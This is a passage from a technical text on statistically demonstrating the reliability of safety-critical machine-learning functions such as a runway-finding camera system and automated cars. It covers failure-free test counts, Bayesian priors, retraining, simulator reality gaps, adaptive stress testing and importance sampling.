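The formula assumes that the testers drew the approaches at random from the operational profile, judged every result correctly and left the function unchanged throughout. It still holds if the function fails more often in fog than in sunshine, because each random draw has the same overall chance of failure, whatever mix of weather the profile contains. If the testers oversample some conditions, they need a separate confidence bound for the weighted failure rate.

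When a function passes this test, testers claim "95% confidence" that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. This means that a function with a failure rate above that limit would have had at most a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that the function has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company built only bad functions, one would occasionally pass and still be bad. To work out how likely a particular function is to be good after it passes, testers also need to estimate how likely it was to be good before the test.

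A test that allows no failures is also hard on good functions. One that fails only once in 100,000 approaches, ten times better than the limit, has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 29,956. The testers can reduce this risk by allowing a failure and running more approaches. With one failure allowed they need about 47,400, and the same good function then passes 92% of the time. These are the rounded numbers for 95% confidence:

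| Limit on the failure rate | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million |

The bottom row applies to the runway finder if it has no independent check. Importance sampling can sometimes reduce these numbers by concentrating tests where failures are likely and then correcting for the uneven sampling.

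Before they start, the testers have to choose how many failures they will allow. Suppose they plan to allow none, see one, and then extend the test to 47,400 approaches, the number required when one failure is allowed. A function that fails once in 10,000 approaches now has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. That chance rises further if they keep extending the test after every failure.

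For any number of failures *k* in *n* tests, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of failure rates that are reasonably consistent with the result. Its upper end, *p*ᵤ, is the rate at which *k* or fewer failures would have a probability of only α/2. Its lower end, *p*ₗ, is the rate at which *k* or more would be equally unlikely:

Σ C(n, i) pᵤⁱ(1 − pᵤ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, for i = 0 to k

Σ C(n, i) pₗⁱ(1 − pₗ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α/2, for i = k to n

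If *k* is zero, the lower end is zero. A pass mark depends only on the upper end, so testers can assign all of α to that end, which gives the numbers in the table.

In its earlier tests, the runway finder failed on 40 of 1,000 low-visibility approaches. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9% to 5.4%, so the measured 4% is a fair estimate of the true rate. On clear days it failed on 1 of 1,000 approaches, and the interval runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%. The true rate on clear days could therefore be more than five times the measured 0.1%, or a small fraction of it.

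### When the tests resemble one another

Suppose the testers collect 100 images from each of 1,000 approaches. Images from the same approach tend to succeed or fail together, so the 100,000 images provide far less evidence than 100,000 independent tests would.

Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of images per approach and ρ is the correlation between results on two images from the same approach. ρ is 0 if the results are independent, and 1 if the function gets either all 100 images from an approach right or all 100 wrong. With ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, so the 100,000 images are equivalent to only about 1,980 independent ones.

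If the function got every image right, 1,980 independent images would support a claim that it gets at most about 0.15% wrong. A tester who treated all 100,000 images as independent would claim 0.003%. Neither figure can be compared with the pass mark, which applies to whole approaches, and the testers have only 1,000 of those. If all 1,000 succeeded, they would support a failure limit of about 3 in 1,000, which is 30 times what the pass mark allows.

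Approaches at the same airport can also resemble each other. Suppose the function will be used at thousands of airports, and the testers fly 300 approaches at each of 100 airports. Even if the correlation ρ between results at the same airport is only 0.01, the design effect is about 4, so the 30,000 approaches provide about as much information as 7,500 independent ones. This correction is only a rough guide when failures are very rare. If the function never fails, the testers can't estimate ρ from the results, so they have to take a value from earlier versions or assume a pessimistic one.

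Failures can also come in runs. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this with two unknowns, the probability that a test fails and the probability that the next test fails when the last one did. If 1 test in 10,000 fails overall, and a failure is followed by another 90% of the time, failures arrive in runs of ten on average, and a new run starts only about once in 100,000 tests. The testers would then need about 300,000 tests without a failure to support a limit of 1 in 10,000, ten times the usual number. This could happen if they flew all their approaches to one airport in sequence, so that a foggy morning caused several failures in a row. Flying a random selection of days and airports avoids most of the problem but makes the programme more expensive.

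### Software that must almost never fail

At 30,000 approaches, the test is expensive but possible. Many critical systems have much stricter limits. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail on average once in about 10 billion hours, or more than 1.1 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years to produce the first failure, and one failure is too few for a precise estimate of the failure rate.

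Butler and Finelli then examined two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as testing reveals it and extrapolate the improvement with a reliability growth model. They used data from an earlier experiment in which a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after one fix to 0.0008 after six. If that trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

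The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of the program and let the versions vote. If three versions each fail independently once in a million runs, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. This shortcut has the same weakness as the freight train's six obstacle detectors. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. The shared failures were measurable only because the versions failed fairly often. Testing whether versions almost never fail together would take as long as testing the whole system.

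The argument assumes that testers learn about the software only from its outputs, that inputs are independent, and that each has the same probability of causing a failure. Butler and Finelli point out that a varying probability would require even more testing. They also found an exception, which they set aside because their subject was real-time control. A system that receives one input a day would need only about 1.3 years of testing if testers can run it at ten inputs a second.

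The runway finder is closer to this exception than to a flight-control computer, since its limit applies to each approach. At three minutes per approach, that limit equals one failure in 500 hours of use. Butler and Finelli would class that as low reliability, well within the range they thought experiments could measure. If the function had to meet a limit of one failure in a billion hours on its own, testers would need about 60 billion approaches. The independent check therefore makes the requirement low enough to test, in addition to catching mistakes in service.

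In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They used Bayesian inference to work out what a person should believe about the software's unknown failure rate after watching the software run. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seems before the test, and updates it with the results.

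Suppose someone begins with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the probability of it surviving another *t* hours is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only a 1-in-11 chance of another 10,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours would require observing a billion hours without a failure first.

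Their result assumes a constant failure rate, test conditions that match real use, and a particular mathematical version of "no opinion". They accept that the last assumption is debatable, but small changes to it would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Someone who can test for only 1,000 hours and wants even odds of a million more without failure must essentially have expected that reliability before the test began.

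Littlewood and Strigini give a good reason to take such requirements seriously, even if they seem absurd. At one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They suggest designing what surrounds the software so that no software has to be that reliable. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry took a similar approach by barring engineers from assuming a software failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 demands.

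In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at the debate, Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit of about that size, though later writers often credited them with one. What testers can show depends on the system, the available evidence and how much someone will pay. By then, faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, such as whether the program that judges the results is right. If that program misses half of all failures, the runway testers need about 60,000 clean approaches instead of 30,000, and they can't tell this from the results.

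Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly at its highest safety level, with the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. The aviation guidance, by contrast, gives no method for predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available ones were not trustworthy.

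### 275 million miles

The best-known use of the zero-failure formula concerns cars. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, asked how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. With each mile as one test, and no deaths, the formula gives:

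n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive 275 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 400 years, because it would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles to observe the roughly 96 deaths needed.

Kalra and Paddock arrive at 275 million miles by assuming that every mile is independent and equally risky, that neither the cars nor their surroundings change, and that nobody dies during the test. They also assume that the human death rate is known exactly, and they compare the cars with all vehicles, including motorcycles. Leaving out motorcycles would lower the human rate and raise the required mileage. Above all, they treat the cars as if nothing were known about them except how far they had driven.

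The number of years also depends on the size of the fleet. In an online discussion among safety engineers in December 2025, Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, asked why anyone should assume only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answered that data from 100,000 cars can show whether a model already on the roads has been safe, but a regulator has to decide whether to let it onto the roads at all. This reply seems logically right to me, though it leaves room for a regulator to start with a few cars and add more as the evidence grows.

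Another reply is to count something more frequent than deaths. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, points out that driverless cars will still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal. About a million miles without a crash would be enough to show that they match the human crash rate, and 100 cars could drive that in a year. But automated cars may crash in different ways. A car that rarely crashes could still have a high death rate if it drags people after collisions. Testing the runway finder for wrong positions, which are far more frequent than hazardous guidance, relies on a similar assumption about how well the check will catch them.

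### Giving credit for what is already known

Before a car goes on the road, engineers review its design, run simulations and test its emergency systems, and a Bayesian calculation can include this knowledge in the prior. But the prior needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and an engineer can usually defend only a statement such as "I am 90% sure that we met our target." Filling in the rest with a mathematically convenient curve adds assumptions that nobody holds, and when the data contain few or no failures, those assumptions can determine the answer.

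Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by keeping the engineer's statement and assuming the worst about everything it doesn't specify. The method has roots in work such as *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), which argues that safety claims are rarely certain and that expert judgment will continue to play a part in them. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to the RAND problem.

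In the example, the company aims for a death rate 100 times lower than the human rate and is 90% confident, before road testing, that it has succeeded. For a test without deaths, the worst prior consistent with this confidence has only two possible rates. It assigns 90% probability to exactly the target rate, since a safer car would be even more likely to finish the test without a death. It assigns the other 10% to a rate just above the human rate, where the car is too dangerous but as hard as possible to tell from an acceptable car.

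The odds that the car is safe enough therefore start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death raises them slightly, and 95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the target, *p* the limit and *c* the required confidence, the number of tests without a failure is approximately:

n ≈ ln[c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ)] / (p − ε)

For the cars, this gives 69 million miles instead of 275 million. If the company is only 10% confident beforehand, the figure rises to 476 million. The two kinds of confidence have different meanings, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues stress, so these figures show how the required evidence changes, but not that one method is more efficient.

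The same formula applies to the runway finder. Suppose its makers aimed for one failure in 100,000 approaches, a tenth of the allowed rate. If they are 90% confident before testing that they succeeded, they need about 8,300 approaches without a failure. At 50% confidence they need about 32,700, slightly more than the ordinary formula requires, and at 10% about 57,100. Prior evidence reduces the testing needed only if it justifies confidence above roughly 56%.

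The 90% figure would be hard to justify. A company might cite its record with the same development method. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a method has succeeded on all of *n* earlier products, someone who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would give exactly 90%. But the company would need to show that the ninth product resembles the first eight and that each of those eight met the target, which could take about 300,000 approaches per product.

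A simpler source of confidence is a safety mechanism that engineers can verify by ordinary means, such as a program that stops the car. Zhao, Robu and colleagues rely on this idea, but they say that how to justify prior beliefs strong enough for the reliability people now want from automated cars is an unsolved problem.

A failure also sharply increases the mileage the method requires. To support a limit of about 4 deaths per billion miles after one death, it requires 3.9 billion miles, even with 90% prior confidence, while a prior that treats all rates as equally likely requires 1.15 billion. The difference arises because the worst case changes after a death, when the engineer's 90% might refer to an almost perfect car. Such a car would almost never kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence for the dangerous alternative.

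Assessors also have to work out the worst prior separately for each kind of claim. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) shows that the prior giving the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate is not the one giving the highest expected failure rate, and that using the wrong one makes the system look safer than the evidence justifies. No amount of testing with the prior above can support a claim that the failure rate is below the target, because the engineer stated no belief about rates below it.

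### Adding up small regions of the input

These methods treat the function as a black box. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, propose using more information about where it fails. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate the classifier's error rate in each. They then estimate the probability of a wrong answer per input by weighting each cell's error rate by its share of real use, as the runway testers did with their three conditions.

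The weld inspector may miss at most 1% of faulty welds. In an invented example, the testers divide pictures of faulty welds into 1,000 cells. The classifier misses 0.3% of the faulty welds in 900 of these cells, which contain 95% of the faulty welds in real production. It misses 12% in the other 100 cells, which contain the remaining 5%. The estimated miss rate is 0.95 × 0.3% + 0.05 × 12% = 0.885%, just within the limit. If the 100 difficult cells really contained 6% of the faulty welds, the miss rate would be 1.002%, just over the limit.

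The method can therefore turn a small error in the profile into a wrong decision. Zhao, Huang and colleagues attach confidence levels to their estimates for this reason, and say that the model shows how hard it is to assess deep learning. The number of cells is also a problem. Ten properties of a picture with ten values each produce 10 billion cells, so testers can examine only a small share and must estimate the rest. The method seems most useful for functions with few inputs, or for finding which cells contribute most to the risk.

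### After retraining

Every calculation so far applies to one version of the function. If the runway finder passes 29,956 approaches and its developers then retrain it with new pictures of snowy runways, the new version needs its own test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) applies the same rule to automated vehicles, whose test miles support a reliability claim only if they come from the same version of the software.

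There is reason to be this strict even when the change was meant as an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can make software worse by any amount, and that the only way to become confident in a fix is to run the software for a long time without a failure arising from it. Retraining makes this harder because it can change the answers to pictures that have nothing to do with snow. Nessler and colleagues note that networks from slightly different training runs often have very similar overall scores even though the networks differ. An unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that the new version succeeds on the same approaches as the old one.

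Growth models do not solve the problem. Zhao, Robu and colleagues applied several of them to 51 months of road tests by Waymo, an automated-driving company, in which human drivers took over 528 times. After correcting the models for their past errors, the researchers estimated that the cars would typically drive 7,000 to 8,000 miles before the next takeover. Such estimates help a company plan its tests, but if the latest update had made the cars much worse, the estimates would not have reflected it until the next failure.

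If a function only interprets pictures, the testers can run a new version on the stored pictures from all 29,956 approaches, which might take days instead of eight years. The bound then applies to the new version, provided that the developers learned nothing from the old test and that the function's answers don't affect the flight path. If an autopilot follows the runway finder, different answers would change the flight path and therefore the pictures.

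Repeated attempts at the test weaken the result even if nobody looks at the pictures. A version that fails once in 10,000 approaches has a 5% chance of passing the test. If the developers submit ten such versions and their results are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. The testers can allow for this by fixing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing the 5% among them. With ten attempts, each version has to complete about 53,000 approaches without a failure.

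Evidence from the old version can still strengthen the prior for the new one. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that use safe operation before a change to argue for safety after it, assuming the change was an improvement. This could help a great deal when there is little data on the new version. For a retrained network, though, that assumption itself needs evidence.

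Keeping part of the system unchanged is another way to preserve evidence. If the developers retrain the runway finder but leave its independent check alone, tests of the check's software remain valid. The check's measured miss rate may no longer hold, because the new network may make different mistakes, including some that the check also makes. The testers therefore have to measure the pair again.

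An operator can also introduce the new version gradually. The 2026 paper describes "confidence bootstrapping", which limits use at first and extends it as failure-free operation accumulates. An airline might begin with approaches on clear days, when the pilots can see the runway, and calculate after each stage how many more approaches the record supports. This keeps the early risk small, but approaches in clear weather add little evidence about how the system performs in fog, and another retraining would interrupt the record again.

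## Using simulation and searching for rare failures

One test aircraft would need about eight years to fly the 29,956 approaches that the runway finder has to pass. A simulated approach takes three minutes if the simulator runs at normal speed, so 100 computers in parallel would finish them all in about 15 hours. The developers could then run a test of this size after every retraining.

Simulation also lets testers try approaches that would be too dangerous to fly, such as one where the function leads the aircraft towards a taxiway in fog. When an approach fails, they can repeat it exactly and change one thing, such as the height of the sun, to see whether it caused the failure. This only works if the simulator gives the same result each time. Otherwise, the failure may disappear for reasons unrelated to the change. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl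 et al., 2026), a survey of 235 studies, points out that some simulators are not this consistent.

In aviation, "certification by analysis" means replacing some physical tests with virtual assessments. According to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner*, this may help new technologies mature faster. It is easiest to defend where engineers have well-tested equations, such as those for the load on a wing. For a camera function, the simulator has to produce images that the network responds to as it would to real ones, and no equation guarantees that.

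The reality gap is the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real one. If the simulator is easier than reality, the function can pass the test and then fail in service, which Lambertenghi and colleagues call false confidence. If something unnatural in the simulated images makes the network fail, the failure is a false alarm, and engineers may spend weeks on a fault that exists only in the simulator.

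### The same network in simulation and in reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured the gap with a small model car that had to stay on an indoor track and avoid obstacles. They built a digital copy of the car and its tracks, and ran two driving systems both in simulation and on the real car. One was a neural network, trained on 50 laps of real driving, that steers directly from camera images. The other was a conventional program that finds obstacles with a depth sensor and plans a path around them.

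They also tried two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car drove around the room, but the driving system received simulated pictures. In the other, called mixed reality, the system received the real car's sensor data with simulated objects added. Both systems completed every run when the obstacles stood on straight sections. The harder cases gave these failure counts:

| Driving system and track | Fully real | Fully simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Mixed reality |
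|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Conventional program, obstacles at a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Conventional program, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

The simulator overstated the network's failures at the bend, where it produced five false alarms. But it understated them in the unfamiliar room, probably because the simulated room lacked the visual differences that caused errors in the real one. Developers therefore can't correct such a simulator by multiplying its failure rate by a fixed factor.

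The experiment had few runs. If simulation made no difference, a split of five failures against none would occur by chance about once in 126 experiments, and a split of three against none about once in ten. So the false alarms at the bend are hard to explain by chance, but the result from the unfamiliar room is weaker evidence. The experiment also used a model car indoors, and the gap may be much larger or smaller for a full-size vehicle.

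Some of the gap came from how the simulated car moved. Given the same throttle for three seconds, it travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were much too tight. But poor simulation of the sensors seems to have mattered more. When the researchers gave the conventional program the true positions of the obstacles, it completed all eight runs at the bend in both simulation and reality. Its real-world failures had come from misjudging where the obstacles were, and the simulated depth sensor was too accurate to cause such mistakes.

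Mixed reality matched the real result in every case. But four failures in eight runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from 16% to 84%, so the match is good evidence that the same kinds of failure occur but poor evidence that they occur equally often. Mixed reality also needs a real vehicle, so it allows far fewer tests than pure simulation. The runway testers could do something similar without flying by adding simulated fog to recordings of real approaches, which would keep the real runway, camera noise and aircraft movements.

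### Checking a simulator before its results count

An applicant who wants credit for simulated tests has to show that the simulator is good enough. Chiaroni considers qualification of simulation tools and models a key condition for a regulator to accept their results, and suggests checking them with real data and comparative tests.

Assessing a simulator starts with its purpose, because the same simulator can be good enough to support one claim but not another. Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey separates six parts of a driving test that can each be real or simulated: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensing, the estimate of the vehicle's position, its motion, and the computer running the software. If the runway finder only displays a position to the pilots, the simulated pictures matter most. If an autopilot follows the runway finder's output, the simulated aircraft also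 has to move like the real one.

The survey found that including real elements in a test does not by itself show that simulation and real-world testing will give the same verdict. Nearly all the studies reported some check, but only 61 of the 235 used measurements from more than one of four groups: sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle motion and safety outcomes. Showing only that simulated images look realistic does not establish whether the vehicle would crash in the same places in simulation and in reality.

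For the runway finder, the most direct check is to recreate real approaches in the simulator and compare the function's answers. Suppose the testers do this for 500 low-visibility approaches and get these invented results:

| | Fails in simulation | Passes in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in reality | 12 | 8 |
| Passes in reality | 9 | 471 |

The function failed on 4.0% of the real approaches and 4.2% of the simulated ones, but the simulator reproduced only 12 of the 20 real failures, and 9 of its 21 failures were false alarms. The overall rates are close only because the 8 missed failures and 9 false alarms nearly cancel out, which might not happen with the next version of the function.

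The testers must then work out how uncertain the simulated results are. Suppose they run a million simulated approaches in low visibility, and 4.2% fail. Subtracting the measured difference of 0.2 percentage points between simulated and real failure rates gives 4.0%. But that difference was measured on only 500 pairs of approaches, so its 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points, and the real failure rate could be anywhere from 2.4% to 5.6%. The 500 real approaches alone would have given a margin of about 1.7 points, so the million simulated ones reduced it by only about 0.1 points.

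A more faithful simulator that reproduced 19 of the 20 real failures, with one false alarm, would have reduced the margin much more, to about 0.6 points. How much real testing a simulator can replace depends on how closely its results match real results case by case, and extra simulated runs cannot make up for a poor match.

The comparison gets harder as the function improves. If it fails only once in 10,000 approaches, 500 real approaches will probably include no failures to compare. The testers can still compare an error they can measure on every approach, such as the distance between the reported centreline and the real one. If the simulated errors are consistently smaller, the simulator is too easy. Even if they match, the testers are still assuming that the rare, very large errors match too.

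The report on the simulator should also state where the simulator's results stop being valid. LARD's synthetic pictures, for example, show clear daylight, so they cannot support a claim about fog. The limits depend on the function as well as the conditions. In the model-car experiment, the simulated unfamiliar room gave the right result for the conventional program and the wrong one for the network. Developers who replace or retrain the function therefore need to repeat at least part of the comparison with reality.

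### Finding failures and counting them

Once testers trust a simulator for a stated purpose, they can use it to find out how the function fails or how often. These aims need different tests. Random runs give a failure rate, unlike a search for failures or a set of hand-picked hard cases, but developers may learn nothing about where the function is weak from 30,000 random runs without a failure.

Searching for failures also requires less accuracy from the simulator than estimating a failure rate does. A failure found in a crude simulator is still useful, because developers can try to reproduce it with a real camera and discard it if they can't. Developers can't check a failure rate this way, because they can't tell from the rate alone which simulated failures were real.

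### Adaptive stress testing

In a realistic simulator, almost any system will fail if conditions are bad enough. For example, an oncoming car can always swerve too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn more from failures that are reasonably likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most likely failure.

The testers first list the disturbances that can occur at each moment, such as gusts, sensor errors or the actions of other pilots, and give each a probability. They also decide what counts as a failure and choose a "miss distance" to measure how close a run came to one. For two aircraft on a collision course, this could be the smallest distance between them.

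A search program then controls the environment. At every time step it chooses a disturbance, and the system under test reacts. Each disturbance adds log *p* to the program's score, where *p* is the disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances lower the score more. The program gets a large bonus if the run ends in a failure, and otherwise a penalty proportional to the miss distance. The miss distance helps early on, when no run has failed, because it shows which runs came closest to failure.

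Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the highest-scoring failure is the most likely one. Suppose a gust shakes the runway camera in each of the last ten seconds of an approach, and each gust is weak with probability 0.9 and strong with probability 0.1. A failure that requires strong gusts in exactly two particular seconds has a probability of 0.9⁸ × 0.1², or 0.43%. One that requires three has a probability of 0.9⁷ × 0.1³, or 0.048%, so the search should prefer the failure that requires two.

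Even this small example has 1,024 possible sequences, and a realistic one has far too many to try. Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which stores the sequences it has tried as a branching tree. At each branch, it selects the disturbance with the highest value of

Q + c √(ln N / n)

where *Q* is the score it expects from that disturbance, *N* is how often it has visited the branch, *n* is how often it has tried the disturbance there, and *c* is a constant that the testers choose. The second term is large for disturbances it has rarely tried, so it keeps exploring. From time to time it adds a new disturbance to the tree, finishes the run at random and uses the result to update the scores along the path.

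Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that the FAA was developing to warn pilots of possible collisions. They had the system only as a finished program with a hidden internal state, so they could not save a simulation halfway and return to it. Instead, the search chose the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator, and replaying the same seeds from the beginning gave exactly the same run. The team searched for likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft and reported those it found to the developers.

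They also ran ACAS X alongside the older system it would replace, and rewarded the search only for near-collisions that the older system avoided and ACAS X failed to prevent. After retraining the runway finder, its developers could use the same method to look for approaches on which the new version fails and the previous one succeeds.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied a version of adaptive stress testing to a task close to the runway finder's. A small neural network steered a simulated Cessna along a taxiway using pictures from a camera on the right wing. In 400 random simulations under four kinds of cloud cover, the network did very well, and after 20 seconds the aircraft was never much more than a metre from the centreline.

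The researchers then used a search program to look for slight changes to the pictures that would make the aircraft fail, meaning stray more than 10 metres from the centreline. Each picture had 128 grey pixels, too many to vary separately, so the program chose only the strength of the change and the direction in which it should push the steering. A mathematical tool then calculated the pixel changes that would push the steering furthest in that direction. The search found no failure when each pixel changed by at most 2.7% of the brightness range, but did at 2.8%. Random changes of up to 3.5% never pushed the aircraft more than 5 metres off the centreline.

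In one sequence, the program turned the aircraft right, then sharply left. The crucial push came as the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. To check whether the gap mattered, the researchers repeated the strategy from different starting points, and the aircraft reached the edge of the taxiway only when it crossed in a gap. None of the 400 random runs had revealed this pattern. Developers can act on such a finding, for example by training the network on more pictures taken between dashes.

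The failure may still be less likely than it sounds. The researchers assumed that small changes to the pictures are more common than large ones, but they had no data on how often real changes look like the ones the tool calculated. Real skid marks and puddles probably do not change the pixels in the most harmful way in picture after picture. Julian and colleagues suggest testing larger marks of this kind and using a real aircraft to check the simulator.

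The search also does not always find the most likely failure. Julian and colleagues let it choose from six disturbance strengths instead of two. The six included the original two, but the most likely failure it found was much less likely than before. Deep reinforcement learning, a different learning method, did better with six strengths and worse with two. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) had found deep reinforcement learning more efficient than tree search and better at finding likely failures. A tester whose search returns nothing should therefore conclude only that this search, with this amount of computing, found no failures.

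Even a perfect search would not give a failure rate. In the gust example, there are 45 ways to place two strong gusts in ten seconds. The probability of failing in this way is 0.43% if only one of them causes a failure and 19% if all 45 do. In both cases, the search could return the same sequence and report the same likelihood for it.

### Importance sampling

If the function's true failure rate is μ, a simple random sample of *n* runs estimates it with a standard error that, as a fraction of μ, is

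√((1 − μ) / (nμ))

Suppose a much better runway finder fails once in a million approaches. To measure this rate with a relative error of 10%, testers need about 100 million runs, which would produce about 100 failures. If each run takes three minutes, 1,000 computers would need about seven months. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how the number of runs needed for a given relative error grows in proportion to 1/μ, where μ is the probability of failure.

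Importance sampling reduces the number by running more of the approaches on which failures are likely, and then correcting for the distortion. Call the probability of an approach *x* in real use *p*(*x*), and let *f*(*x*) be 1 if the function fails on it and 0 if it succeeds. The testers draw approaches from a different distribution, *q*(*x*). The failure rate does not change if they multiply and divide each term by *q*(*x*):

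μ = Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The last expression is an average over approaches drawn from *q*, in which each failure counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. This weight is the likelihood ratio. If the test makes an approach 1,000 times as common as it is in real use, a failure on it counts as a thousandth of a failure. After *n* runs, the estimate is:

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x)/q(x)

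Suppose all the failures occur when low sun reflects off a wet runway into the camera. This happens on one approach in 1,000, and the function fails on one in 1,000 of those approaches. The testers simulate only approaches with glare, so every weight is 0.001. After 100,000 runs they can expect about 100 failures, and the estimate is 0.001 × 100/100,000, or one in a million. The relative error is again about 10%, but this takes only a thousandth of the runs.

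The saving depends on the assumption that the function never fails without glare. Suppose it also fails on one in 500,000 approaches without glare, perhaps because of freshly painted taxiways. The true failure rate is then about three in a million. The testers will still report one in a million, give or take 10%, because they never simulated the approaches where two-thirds of the failures occur. More runs with glare would narrow that margin without correcting the estimate.

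The estimate is right on average only if *q*(*x*) is above zero for every approach on which the function can fail in real use, but a tiny probability is hardly better than zero. Arief and colleagues analyse a case with one random quantity that follows a normal distribution centred on zero and causes a failure when it is very high or very low. A tester who knows only about the high failures shifts the distribution upward to produce more of them.

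For example, if failures occur above 4 and below −3, the true failure rate is about 0.14%. A tester who centres the curve on 4 has about a one in 800 billion chance per run of seeing a value below −3. In practice, she will therefore estimate the failure rate at 0.003%, about 44 times too low. Her usual check, the spread of the weighted results, will show no problem. If a value below −3 did turn up, its weight would be nearly 500 million and the estimate would jump.

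A sensible precaution is to spend some runs on the other conditions too. In the glare example, if 3 million random approaches without glare produced no failures, this would show with 95% confidence that other conditions contribute at most about one failure in a million approaches. Together with the runs in glare, this would support an upper bound of about 2.2 failures in a million. This bound is weaker than the original estimate, but it no longer assumes that the testers know where all the failures are, and it still takes only about a thirtieth of the 100 million ordinary runs.

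Like any weighted failure rate, the estimate is also only as accurate as the operational profile. If glare is twice as common as the testers assumed, failures in glare will be twice as common as they estimated.

The ideal *q* would draw only approaches that fail, in proportion to their real probability, and a single run would then give the exact failure rate. But as *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) explains, constructing this *q* requires already knowing that rate. Practical methods need many examples of failures to approximate it.

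The cross-entropy method starts with an easier problem, such as estimating how often the reported centreline is more than 5 metres off, and moves the sampling towards the worst cases. It then repeats this with thresholds of 10 and 15 metres. Another method, splitting, copies the runs that get closest to a failure and continues each copy with different random events. Both methods can concentrate on one kind of failure and miss another that looked harmless in the early stages. A stress test can suggest kinds of failure to include, but it cannot show that none are missing.

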